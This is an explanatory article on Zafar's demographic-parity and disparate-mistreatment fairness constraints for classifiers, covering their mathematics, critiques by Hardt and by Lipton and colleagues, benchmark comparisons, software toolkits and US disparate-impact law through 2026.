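# The influence and critiques of Muhammad Bilal Zafar's fairness criteria

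## The two criteria and how they work, 2015 to 2017

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants to accept or refuse, using a rule it derives from past cases. Employers, banks and courts use classifiers to help make decisions about people, and since about 2008 computer scientists have looked for ways to measure and limit how unfairly these programs treat social groups. Muhammad Bilal Zafar's two fairness criteria came from this research. One requires similar acceptance rates for different groups, and the other requires similar error rates. Each came with a method for training a classifier to meet it, and both methods became standard points of comparison and targets of criticism in research on fair machine learning.

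Zafar, now a professor of computer science at Ruhr University Bochum, developed both methods as a doctoral student at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany. The co-authors on both were Isabel Valera and Zafar's two doctoral advisers, Krishna P. Gummadi and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez.

### The covariance constraint

The classifiers divide people into two classes by drawing a boundary. The features of each person, such as age, education or number of earlier convictions, form a list of numbers x. Training picks a list of weights θ, one per feature, so that the weighted sum d(x) = θᵀx is positive for people in the positive class and negative for the rest. The decision boundary is the set of points where the sum is zero. Zafar's papers call d(x) the signed distance to that boundary, which is correct up to a scaling factor. Its sign shows which side a person is on, and its size shows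 how far away they are.

During training, the program compares its decisions ŷ with the true labels y of past cases (both are either 1 or −1) and adjusts the weights to minimize the loss L(θ), a total penalty for errors. The trained classifier still makes some errors. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative true label whom the classifier puts in the positive class. The false negative rate is the share of people with a positive true label whom it puts in the negative class.

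Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, set out to control how often each group receives a positive decision. They published a fuller version at a conference in 2017. Write z for the sensitive attribute, a trait such as gender or race on which the law or ethics restricts decisions, and code its two values as 0 and 1. The ideal is then

P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1),

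a condition known as demographic parity. Zafar's papers call its absence "disparate impact", a term that they borrow from US discrimination law. A looser version, the p%-rule, requires the lower group's positive rate to be at least p% of the higher group's, and US enforcement practice uses 80 as a rule of thumb for p.

Adding either condition directly to the training problem works badly. Ordinary training is tractable because the loss is convex, meaning that its graph is bowl-shaped and any path that keeps going downhill ends at the lowest point. The share of a group on the positive side of the boundary is not a convex function of the weights. It is also flat almost everywhere, because a slight shift in the boundary leaves both acceptance rates unchanged unless someone crosses it, in which case a rate jumps. A search procedure that works by small steps therefore has no slope to follow.

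The authors' way out was to constrain the signed distances instead of the decisions. They limit the covariance between group membership and signed distance over the N people in the training data:

|(1/N) Σ (z − z̄) d(x)| ≤ c

Here z̄ is the average of z, and c is a threshold that the designer chooses. With two groups of sizes N₀ and N₁, the expression between the bars works out as N₀N₁/N² times the difference between the groups' average signed distances, so the constraint keeps those averages close together. Equal averages do not guarantee equal acceptance rates, which makes the constraint a relaxation, an easier condition that stands in for the one actually wanted. What the relaxation buys is convexity. The signed distance is a linear function of the weights, hence so is the covariance, and the training problem keeps its bowl shape. For logistic regression, a common classifier that turns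 d(x) into a probability by p(y = 1 | x, θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θᵀx)), the whole problem reads:

minimize −Σ log p(y | x, θ)
subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σ (z − z̄) θᵀx ≤ c

A solver can find the best weights for any given c. In their experiments, Zafar and colleagues trained an unconstrained classifier, measured its covariance, and then set c to smaller and smaller fractions of it. The sensitive attribute enters only through the constraint, so the trained classifier doesn't need it to make predictions. An attribute with five values becomes five yes-or-no attributes, each with its own constraint. No formula converts c into p. Zafar and colleagues observed that p rose as c fell, but they note that the exact relation depends on the classifier and the data.

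A second version of the method turns the problem round. It minimizes the covariance subject to a limit on lost accuracy:

minimize |(1/N) Σ (z − z̄) d(x)|
subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*)

where θ* are the weights of the unconstrained classifier and γ is the extra loss that the designer will tolerate. With γ = 0.05 the training loss may grow by 5%. A finer variant sets a separate limit for each person, which can protect people whom the unconstrained classifier accepted from losing their place. The motive came partly from data on 41,188 customers of a bank, where the task was to predict who would subscribe to a term deposit. The first version of the method equalized the age groups there only by moving younger and older customers out of the positive class, which is of little use to a bank that wants to find subscribers. The variant with individual limits added people from both age groups instead,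 at a greater cost in accuracy.

The trade-off is clearest in an artificial test in the journal version, which merges the two methods. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Constraints*, simulated 4,000 people, half of them with positive labels, and made group membership correlate with the labels. An unconstrained logistic regression was 87% accurate and accepted 33% of one group and 74% of the other. A moderate limit on the covariance brought the acceptance rates to 44% and 62%, with 82% accuracy, and a tight limit brought them to 50% and 51%, with 74% accuracy. In a second dataset with a stronger correlation between group and label, acceptance rates of 47% and 46% came with only 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the true labels differ between groups, any classifier that satisfies demographic parity must misclassify some people, because even a perfect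 classifier would violate it.

The result was milder on real data. On census records of 45,222 people, the unconstrained classifier predicted an income above $50,000 for 8% of the women and 26% of the men, with an accuracy of 0.846. When the authors' constrained classifier could use gender as a feature, its accuracy was 0.839 and the gap between women and men was 0.09. Setting different score thresholds for women and men reduced the gap to 0.01, with an accuracy of 0.828. When the authors loosened these thresholds to allow a gap closer to the constrained classifier's, accuracy rose to 0.840 and the gap to 0.07, so the simpler technique did slightly better on both measures.

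### Disparate mistreatment

Demographic parity does not depend on whether decisions are correct. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) proposed a criterion that does in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*. They say a classifier has disparate mistreatment if its error rates differ between groups. The criterion has five forms because there are several ways to count errors. Each form requires one error rate to be the same for z = 0 and z = 1.

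| Rate that must match | Errors as a share of | Probability of ŷ ≠ y |
|---|---|---|
| Overall misclassification rate | everyone in the group | given z |
| False positive rate | people whose true label is negative | given y = −1 and z |
| False negative rate | people whose true label is positive | given y = 1 and z |
| False omission rate | people with a negative decision | given ŷ = −1 and z |
| False discovery rate | people with a positive decision | given ŷ = 1 and z |

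Which form matters depends on whom the mistake harms. For pretrial detention, Zafar and his coauthors suggest equal false positive rates, because locking up an innocent person is worse than releasing a guilty one. For loans, they suggest equal false negative rates, so that creditworthy people in one group are not refused more often than those in another. False discovery rates may matter more when a positive decision is expensive, as with some medical treatments. The five forms generally cannot all hold at once when groups differ in their base rates, the shares of each group whose true label is positive.

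To show how the criterion relates to older ones, Zafar and his coauthors made up an example in which three classifiers decide whether the police should stop each of six pedestrians on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon.

| Person | Bulge in clothing | Near a crime scene | Has a weapon | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | stop | stop |
| Male 2 | yes | no | yes | stop | stop | – |
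| Male 3 | no | yes | no | stop | – | stop |
| Female 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | – | stop |
| Female 2 | yes | no | no | stop | stop | stop |
| Female 3 | no | no | yes | – | stop | – |

C1 makes the same decision for any man and woman with the same two clues, so it passes the test of equal treatment. But it violates demographic parity because it stops all three men and only two of the three women. It also misses one of the two armed women while catching both armed men, so its false negative rate is 0.5 for women and 0 for men. C2 satisfies demographic parity because it stops two people of each sex, but it stops Male 1 and not Female 1, whose clues are identical. It is right about every man, but it stops the one unarmed woman and misses an armed one. The older criteria miss this case because the equal number of stops hides which people C2 stops.

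C3 has equal error rates for men and women. In each group it misses one of the two armed people and stops the only unarmed one, so it also stops two people of each sex. But it treats Male 2 and Female 2 differently even though their clues match. It is also wrong about four of the six people, compared with three for C1 and two for C2, which shows that equal error rates are compatible with poor decisions for everyone. The example favors C3 because two of the three people in each group carry a weapon, and when base rates are equal, equal error rates do not conflict with equal stop rates.

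To train a classifier for this criterion, the authors reused the covariance idea and restricted it to people about whom the classifier is wrong. They replaced d(x) with

g(y, x) = min(0, y·d(x))

If the decision is correct, y and d(x) have the same sign, their product is positive, and the minimum is zero. If it is wrong, the product is negative and g records how far the person lies on the wrong side of the boundary. Someone with a negative label and a signed distance of 2 contributes −2, while someone with a positive label at the same spot contributes nothing. The constraint then becomes

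|(1/N) Σ (z − z̄) g(y, x)| ≤ c

Zafar and his coauthors target false positives alone by multiplying y·d(x) by (1 − y)/2, which is 1 for negative labels and 0 for positive ones. The factor (1 + y)/2 does the same for false negatives, and a designer who wants both rates equal imposes both constraints. The method covers the first three forms in the table of rates. Zafar and his coauthors left false omission and false discovery rates for later because of the computational difficulty.

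The restriction to errors makes the problem non-convex. The minimum of zero and a linear function is concave, shaped like an upside-down bowl. Zafar and colleagues call it convex, a slip that does not affect their conclusion. In the constraint's sum, the terms for people with z = 1 have the positive weight 1 − z̄ and stay concave, while the terms for people with z = 0 have the negative weight −z̄, which makes them convex. The constraint therefore adds a convex part to a concave part.

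Zafar and colleagues solved problems of this form with a solver that Shen, Diamond and colleagues presented in *Disciplined Convex-Concave Programming* (2016). It starts from some initial weights, replaces the parts that break convexity with straight-line approximations at that point, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats the procedure from the solution. Early rounds may violate the constraints, with a penalty that rises from round to round up to a ceiling. Shen and colleagues describe the procedure as a heuristic whose result generally depends on the starting point. It looks for a local optimum, a solution better than its neighbours, but a better one may exist elsewhere. The acceptance-rate method is convex, which guarantees that no solution is better than the optimum it finds.

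How well the constraints work also depends on the pattern of errors. In artificial data where one group had more false positives and the other more false negatives, a constraint on either rate corrected the disparity in both, and accuracy fell only from 0.79 to 0.76. The constraints worked less well when one group had more of both errors. In the 2019 version, a constraint on false negatives alone then raised that group's false positive rate from 0.30 to 0.69. With both constraints, the classifier put nearly everyone in the positive class, which gave the two groups false positive rates of 0.80 and 0.85 and false negative rates of 0.02 and 0.01. Its accuracy dropped from 0.81 to 0.58.

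### Group-specific thresholds and the COMPAS experiment

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed an equivalent notion at the same time, "equalized odds", in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It requires the decision to be independent of group membership once the true outcome is fixed. For yes-or-no decisions, that means equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates across groups. Because the true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate, this matches disparate mistreatment when both false positive and false negative rates are constrained. Their weaker condition, "equal opportunity", equalizes only the true positive rate.

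Unlike Zafar's team, Hardt and colleagues leave training unchanged and adjust the finished score with group-specific thresholds. As a group's threshold moves, its false positive and true positive rates trace out a curve, and equalized odds requires both groups to have the same pair of rates. If the curves do not meet at a useful point, the adjusted classifier picks at random between two thresholds for some people, which in effect lowers its performance for one group to the level of the other. Equal opportunity needs only one fixed threshold per group, with no randomness. Hardt and colleagues proved that this adjustment, applied to the best possible score, gives the best possible classifier under their condition. However, the adjustment requires each person's group membership at the time of decision, which privacy or discrimination law may rule out, whereas Zafar's method can work without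 it.

Zafar and colleagues compared the approaches on records that the news organization ProPublica had collected about people in Broward County, Florida, who had been assessed with COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. They trained their own logistic regression on 5,278 people, 3,175 black and 2,103 white, rather than testing COMPAS itself. The model used age, gender, race, earlier offences and type of charge to predict who would reoffend within two years. A positive decision here is unwelcome because it predicts reoffending. Without constraints, the false positive rate was 0.35 for black people and 0.17 for white people, and the false negative rate was 0.31 for black people and 0.61 for white people. Each gap in the table is the rate for black people minus the rate for white people, and the three adjusted classifiers are designed to reduce the gaps in both rates at once.

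| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.668 | 0.18 | −0.30 |
| Covariance constraints | 0.661 | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| Heavier penalties for one group's errors | 0.660 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Group-specific thresholds | 0.645 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The constraints removed most of the disparity while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. The thresholds removed nearly all of it but lowered accuracy by more than two points. The third row shows the paper's own crude baseline, which retrains the classifier with growing penalties on the errors that burden one group. On these data it reduced both gaps slightly more than the covariance method did, at almost the same accuracy, but on the artificial datasets it was often far worse.

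Zafar and colleagues attributed the leftover gaps to the small sample, with 2,639 people in each training set. In 2019 they also found a fault in the formula. The 2017 constraint averages false positives over everyone in a group, including people with positive labels, who cannot be false positives. This is not a problem when base rates are equal, but 52% of the black people in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white people. When base rates differ in this way, equal averages tend to leave black people with the higher false positive rate and white people with the higher false negative rate, and both leftover gaps were in that direction. Zafar and colleagues corrected the formula by averaging only over people with the relevant true label. The gaps shrank to −0.02 and −0.03 at an accuracy of 0.654, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 at an accuracy of 0.632 for the thresholds. They had also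 increased the training share from half of the data to 70%, so the correction may not account for all of the improvement.

Every classifier in the COMPAS comparison used race when deciding, so the experiment did not test the method's main practical attraction, which is that it can make decisions without race. The journal version offers some evidence on this from 5,832 police stops in New York in 2012. The constrained classifier's accuracy was 0.726 with race as a feature and 0.642 without it, for gaps of roughly similar size.

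### When to use which criterion

Zafar and colleagues recommend comparing either acceptance rates or error rates between groups, depending on whether the training labels can be trusted. They recommend demographic parity when the labels record only what biased people decided in the past, as may happen in recruiting, because a classifier that agrees with those labels equally often for both groups still repeats the bias. They recommend avoiding disparate mistreatment when the labels record what actually happened, because differences in acceptance rates may then be justified and eliminating them could mean rejecting qualified candidates. Zafar's doctoral thesis likewise ties disparate mistreatment to situations with unbiased ground truth.

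The distinction is harder to draw than the advice suggests. The 2017 paper uses lending both as a case for equal false negative rates and as a case where past decisions are unreliable. Both can be right, depending on whether the label is a loan officer's approval or the borrower's repayment, but a bank learns about repayment only from people it lent to. The New York data have the same defect, since they show who carried a weapon only among people the police chose to stop.

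Hardt and colleagues were more critical of demographic parity. They objected that a lender could satisfy it by choosing qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages matched, and that it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever outcomes differ between groups. But they also proved a limit that applies to their own criterion and to Zafar's. Suppose one lender's most accurate score uses a proxy, such as the language applicants speak at home, which reveals their group but has no other bearing on repayment. Another's uses only income, which differs between groups and directly determines the chance of repayment. Many people would call the first score discriminatory and the second not. Hardt and colleagues constructed a case in which both produce the same joint statistics of group, score and outcome, so no test based only on those quantities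 can distinguish them.

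## The 2018 critique of group-blind classifiers, and the law

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) criticized methods that, like Zafar's, use the sensitive attribute in training but withhold it from the finished classifier. Their paper, *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. They called these methods "disparate learning processes" and claimed that hiding the attribute reduces accuracy and can harm members of the group the method is supposed to help. They argued that using the attribute openly, through group-specific thresholds, works better.

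### The argument for separate thresholds

Let r(x, z) be the true probability that a person with features x in group z has a positive label, and let d be 1 if the classifier accepts the person and 0 if it does not. The expected accuracy is then

P(y = −1) + 2·E[d·(r − 0.5)]

The first term is the same for every classifier. Accepting a person raises the second term if their r is above 0.5 and lowers it if their r is below 0.5, so the most accurate rule accepts everyone whose r is above 0.5.

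Suppose this rule accepts too large a share of group a and too small a share of group b. Narrowing the gap means rejecting some people in a or accepting more in b. Rejecting someone with r = 0.55 lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.1, while rejecting someone with r = 0.95 lowers it by 0.9. Changing the decisions for people with r closest to 0.5 therefore loses the least accuracy, and this amounts to raising the cut-off for a and lowering it for b. Lipton and colleagues adapted a result by Corbett-Davies and colleagues to prove that such thresholds are optimal under demographic parity, under the p%-rule and under a cap on the difference in acceptance rates. A group-blind classifier that accepts the same share of each group is less accurate than these thresholds unless it makes exactly the same decisions.

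The behavior of a group-blind classifier depends on how much the other features, x, reveal about group membership, z. If they reveal it completely, then z = g(x) for some function g, and any rule f(x, z) that openly uses z can be replaced by f(x, g(x)), which makes the same decisions without using z directly. A flexible enough training method will learn this disguised rule because it is the most accurate one available. Lipton and colleagues thought the disguised rule should be no less legally suspect than the open one, though they conceded that the other features are unlikely to reveal group membership completely.

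More often the features only partly reveal the attribute. The classifier can then raise one group's acceptance rate only by favoring people who resemble that group. This may cost women whose features are typical of men their places and give places to men whose features are typical of women. Separate thresholds for each group avoid this because they keep the order of candidates within each group. A designer can also set them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place.

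### Tests of Zafar's code

Lipton and colleagues ran the code that Zafar's team had published. They first tested it on 2,000 simulated job candidates. In the simulation, past employers had hired on work experience alone, and a candidate with about ten years of it had an even chance of being hired. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, so employers had hired far more men. Women also had longer hair on average, but hair length had played no part in hiring.

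The constrained classifier hired women at 105% of the men's rate, but did so by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience whom employers would have hired before. It also hired several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough.

Lipton and colleagues acknowledged that few employers would give a classifier data on hair length. Their second test used about 9,000 real applications to a master's program in computer science at a large US university. The faculty had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabeling 25% of the admitted women as rejected. Features such as country of origin and field of interest were only weak clues to gender. A model trained to guess gender scored 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

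The unconstrained classifier admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The constraint raised this to 77.6% at most and rejected 43 applicants whom the unconstrained classifier had admitted, including 5 women. Thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and about 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than one percentage point. The two methods therefore performed almost equally at the same accuracy, and the constraint's main disadvantage was that it could not raise the ratio above 77.6%. Five women is a small number in a test set of roughly 4,500 applicants, but it shows that the harm can occur with realistic features.

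The researchers also compared the methods on five public datasets, two of which are in the table. Each percentage is one group's positive rate relative to the other's, so 100% means demographic parity. Accuracy is in brackets.

| Classifier | Income above $50,000, women and men | Customer departures, by marital status |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 31% (0.85) | 49% (0.80) |
| Zafar's constraint | 29% (0.85) | 84% (0.79) |
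| Group-specific thresholds | 52.9% (0.85) | 100.2% (0.79) |

On the customer data, the constraint removed most of the disparity, and thresholds removed the rest with no further loss of accuracy. The income result is harder to interpret because it comes from census records like those Zafar's team had used, and in that team's experiments a tighter constraint did narrow the gap between women and men. The failure here may therefore come from how the code ran in this comparison. Lipton and colleagues attributed some of the uneven results to the method's approximations and based their argument on the theorem.

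### How far the argument reaches error rates

All of these tests concern acceptance rates. For disparate mistreatment, Lipton and colleagues showed that the most accurate rule with equal false positive rates also uses a separate threshold for each group. The comparison includes group-blind rules, so no group-blind rule with equal false positive rates can be more accurate. Lipton and colleagues said their results do not directly cover equality of opportunity, but Hardt and colleagues' earlier optimality proof largely fills that gap.

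Lipton and colleagues did not test Zafar's error-rate constraints, but data on New York police stops offer some evidence of how withholding race affects accuracy under them. With constraints on both error rates, withholding race lowered the accuracy of Zafar and colleagues' classifier by about eight percentage points. With race available, equalizing the error rates lowered accuracy by only about 2.5 points from the unconstrained 0.751, and Hardt and colleagues' thresholds reached 0.722. With a constraint on false negatives alone, withholding race lowered accuracy less, from 0.743 to 0.705.

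Race was unusually predictive of carrying a weapon in this sample. Zafar and colleagues had balanced the sample so that half of the people in it carried one, which left a weapon rate of 83% among the white people and 43% among the black people. A classifier should lose less by ignoring an attribute that is less predictive of the outcome.

### Zafar's reply

The 2019 article does not mention the critique, but Zafar answered it in a doctoral thesis, *Discrimination in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019). Zafar accepted that a group-blind classifier can at best match the accuracy of separate thresholds, but objected that the theorem assumes the true probabilities are known. Real classifiers estimate them from limited data, and Zafar cited work by Woodworth and colleagues showing that thresholds added after training can then fall short of the optimum. Lipton and colleagues had expressed a similar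 reservation, but their thresholds still performed well with estimated probabilities, so the objection does little to explain the results above.

Zafar also raised the practical objection that a decision maker may not know a person's group or may be legally barred from considering it. If an auditor changed only the recorded race on an application, a threshold-based decision could change, but a group-blind classifier would return the same answer.

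This defense relies on a narrow meaning of "disparate treatment". In a footnote to the 2019 article, Zafar and colleagues recognized that the legal doctrine also covers people who deliberately discriminate through a feature correlated with the protected attribute. They set such cases aside because the intent is hard to detect, and counted only explicit use of the attribute. Zafar suggested that examining the chosen features, or bringing a disparate impact claim, could catch a designer who hides discrimination in proxy features.

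Neither objection helps the short-haired women in the simulation. The variant of Zafar's method that sets a separate loss limit for each person comes closest to an answer, since it could protect such women. But the limits apply to people in the training data, so they don't guarantee protection for new applicants. They also don't prevent the classifier from rewarding hair length when selecting additional people.

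Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, added an objection about incentives. In the admissions example, a group-blind classifier favors applicants in subfields that already attract many women, such as human-computer interaction, and penalizes those in male-dominated subfields such as machine learning. This hurts women in the subfields where women are scarcest and gives future applicants a reason to avoid those subfields. Fazelpour and Lipton offered no evidence that applicants respond this way, and applicants could do so only if they had some idea of what the classifier rewards. The 2017 paper identified a similar incentive for the designer, who can improve the method's results by adding features that predict group membership but not performance.

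### Legal doctrine

The main US statute behind the terms "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact" is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. Lipton and colleagues preferred "treatment parity" and "impact parity" for the technical conditions, because a classifier can satisfy them and still break the law.

The difference is clearest for disparate treatment, which in US law centers on intent. Drawing on the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, Zafar writes in his thesis that a decision-maker can commit it by considering group membership explicitly or by relying on other factors with the intent to discriminate. A lender who refuses a whole neighborhood because of its racial makeup commits disparate treatment without recording anyone's race. A group-blind classifier therefore rules out only the explicit use of group membership. By Zafar's account, direct discrimination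 in EU law does not require intent, so a designer's good intentions would be a weaker defense there.

Disparate impact involves more than a difference in acceptance rates. A Title VII claim that reaches trial has three steps, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion:

1. The complaining party shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
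2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The complaining party can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The 80% rule of thumb helps only with the first step. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes such analysis as a statistical method, not a theory of discrimination. An employer that falls below the 80% threshold may still win at the second step, so a classifier that meets the p%-rule satisfies a guideline rather than the legal test.

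Zafar and colleagues presented the second version of their method, which minimizes the covariance under a cap on lost accuracy, as a way to comply with the business necessity clause. But the cap only loosely matches the clause, because accuracy measures how well the classifier reproduces the training labels, while the clause requires the employer's criterion to relate to the job. A classifier that copies biased hiring decisions could meet a strict cap and still fail that requirement.

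The method fits the third step better, because it searches for a less unequal classifier that performs about as well. But the setting γ = 0, which Zafar and colleagues recommend for maximum fairness with no loss in accuracy, usually has no effect with logistic regression. The weights that minimize the loss are normally unique, so only the unconstrained classifier meets the cap on training loss. A useful search has to allow a little extra training loss and then check whether accuracy has fallen.

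Group-specific thresholds face a more direct obstacle. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on employment-related tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. This seems to cover classifiers that score job applicants. Zafar's practical objection therefore has considerable force in hiring, however much more accurate group-specific thresholds may be.

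It is less clear whether the law permits group-blind correction. The main case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters outperformed the others, then discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment, because the department lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would be liable.

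Zafar and colleagues cited *Ricci* as a warning against demographic parity where labels are reliable, and argued that equal error rates avoid such "reverse discrimination". The ruling does not support that contrast. The Court objected to a race-based action taken without enough evidence to justify it, and an employer could also take such an action to equalize error rates. Lipton and colleagues pointed to a better argument for Zafar's method, which is that it resembles designing a fairer test in advance, so nobody loses a result they have already earned.

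Equal error rates have no clear counterpart in either doctrine. In his thesis, Zafar names two legal forms of discrimination and introduces disparate mistreatment as a new measure. Error rates might still serve as evidence at the second step of a disparate impact claim. If a test rejects qualified women much more often than qualified men, the employer will find it harder to argue that the test measures ability to do the job.

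### US enforcement in late 2026

Zafar's methods were developed when federal agencies enforced disparate impact rules, which gave employers a reason to reduce unequal outcomes. President Trump reversed that policy with an executive order on April 23, 2025. Its stated purpose, according to the law firm Taft's *Executive Order 14281*, is "to eliminate the use of disparate impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order requires all agencies to give such enforcement low priority and the Attorney General to repeal or amend the disparate impact regulations under Title VI, which bars racial discrimination in federally funded programs.

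The agencies have largely complied. Representative Scott noted in a letter to the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the agency had announced in September 2025 that it would end its disparate impact investigations. The Justice Department rescinded parts of its Title VI regulations in December 2025. The Education Department dropped its disparate impact rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive rules in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, the source of the 80% rule. The National Law Review reported that the federal agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

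In its June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel went beyond a change in priorities and concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to likely intent. In its view, selection procedures are presumed to be job-related, and only irrational or arbitrary ones can create liability. An employer who accepted this reading would have little legal reason to impose any fairness constraint on a classifier.

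The employer might also have a reason not to. The Office of Legal Counsel argued that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination "when motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance". When the sensitive attribute is race, a designer adds Zafar's constraint for that purpose, so on this view hiding race from the finished classifier would give no legal protection. Zafar's thesis had relied on the opposite reading of recent Supreme Court decisions by the scholar MacCarthy, who argued in 2017 that changing an algorithm with variables that do not explicitly refer to race would not trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. Zafar left open whether using race only in training would trigger it.

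The opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind the courts. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former federal officials replied that it relies on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and ignores how the majority reconciled the two doctrines. Title VII's disparate impact provisions remain in the statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue under them. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argued that these provisions apply to AI hiring tools as they do to any other screening device. An employer deciding in late 2026 whether to constrain a classifier therefore has to weigh a possible private claim over unequal outcomes against a possible federal claim over the constraint.

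## Use as baselines, and tests of the relaxation, from 2018

Zafar's team released its Python code, so other researchers could run the methods on their own data without reimplementing them. The software page *Fairness in Classification* lists three kinds of constraint for logistic regression, based on acceptance rates, error rates, and what each group would prefer.

### Comparative studies

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) ran the first large comparison in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*. They picked four fairness methods, one of them Zafar's acceptance-rate method, partly because the source code was freely available. The others altered the training data, added a fairness penalty to the loss, or trained a separate model for each group. The five datasets covered census incomes, German credit records, two versions of the Broward County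 records, and the 118 exam results from the *Ricci* case. They tested every method on the same ten random splits of each dataset, with two thirds of the people for training and one third for testing.

No method was both fairer and more accurate than the rest on all five datasets. For treating women and men equally in the census data, Friedler and colleagues thought Zafar's method potentially offered the best balance of fairness and accuracy. But the ratio between the two groups' acceptance rates varied so much from one train-test split to the next that they doubted whether the method was the best choice. The variation grew when they combined race and sex into a single attribute. Earlier papers had often reported fairness on one split, and Friedler and colleagues recommended using several.

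They also found that many fairness measures rise and fall together. They consider error rates by group plus one comparison of acceptance rates a good minimal set. Zafar's two criteria compare these same rates.

In *Through the Data Management Lens*, Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2021) ran a broader test of 18 variants of 13 methods on census, COMPAS and German credit data. The variants included two forms of Zafar's acceptance-rate method and one of his error-rate method. Every method reduced the disparity it targeted, but its effect on other disparities was unpredictable, and again no method was best overall. On the census data, ordinary logistic regression already had similar error rates for women and men but very different acceptance rates, so methods that equalized acceptance rates tended to lose more accuracy than methods that equalized error rates. Zafar's acceptance-rate variant with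 a cap on lost accuracy was an exception, as its design would suggest.

Unlike Friedler's team, Islam and colleagues found most methods stable across different splits of the data. But this finding describes 18 variants as a group, so it does little to dispel the doubt about Zafar's method on the census data. When the training data contained errors, methods that act before or during training often missed their fairness targets, while methods that adjust a finished classifier were less affected.

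In the study, methods that adjust a finished classifier were on average 2–5% less accurate than methods with the same fairness target that act earlier. This result counts against the three adjustments tested more than against the group-specific thresholds that Lipton and colleagues defend, because none of the three was the optimal threshold rule from their theorem. One randomly changed decisions near the boundary, another changed the decisions of randomly chosen people, and the third worked from the finished yes-or-no decisions instead of the underlying scores.

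Later benchmarks paid more attention to how researchers run such comparisons. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark for methods that act during training, repeated the warning that small changes in data preparation and splitting can change the results significantly. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) focused on the datasets and introduced FairGround, a corpus meant to make fairness research more robust and reproducible.

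### Toolkits and the question of the name

Some software packages include Zafar's training method, such as the R package fairml, which offers it for logistic regression and extends the covariance constraint to linear regression. The March 2026 version of *Fair Models in Machine Learning* (Scutari, 2026) still listed the method. However, the package's standard functions use a modified constraint, and separate functions with names ending in "orig" use the original. A researcher who runs the standard function as a "Zafar baseline" is therefore testing a variant of the method.

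The same applies to mlr3fairness, a larger R toolkit whose *Classification Fair Logistic Regression With Covariance Constraints Learner* calls fairml's standard function. In Python, the fairpy library includes the acceptance-rate method but omits one of the original code's options.

Other packages are relevant here mainly for how they measure disparities. *FFB* describes AIF360 and Fairlearn as two well-known fairness packages. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* explains how to compare acceptance rates and error rates between groups, and Oracle's toolkit includes similar measures. These functions can audit a classifier trained with Zafar's constraint, but they do not impose the constraint. An example notebook for AIF360 loads several corrective methods, though not Zafar's, including reweighted training data and adversarial training, in which a second model tries to guess the sensitive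 attribute.

All three of these toolkits use Hardt and colleagues' term "equalized odds", which has become the usual name in software. Islam and colleagues applied it to Zafar's own error-rate method. "Disparate mistreatment" is now used mostly in work that discusses Zafar's papers directly. Zafar's term is broader because it covers five kinds of error rate, while equalized odds covers two. Oracle's list has separate entries for equal false omission rates, equal false discovery rates and equal overall error rates, which Zafar had grouped under one name.

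### Why zero covariance can hide a disparity

Friedler and colleagues wrote incorrectly that setting the covariance threshold c to 0 forces the outcome to be completely independent of the sensitive attribute. It only makes the groups' average distances from the decision boundary equal. Their acceptance rates can still differ, because a few people far from the boundary can offset many people close to it.

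Suppose each group has four members, with these signed distances:

| Group | Signed distances | Average | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 0 | 75% |
| B | −1, −1, −1, 3 | 0 | 25% |

The averages are equal, so the covariance is 0 and the classifier satisfies even the strictest constraint. Yet it accepts three times as many people from group A as from group B. In A, one strong rejection offsets three narrow acceptances, while in B, one strong acceptance offsets three narrow rejections.

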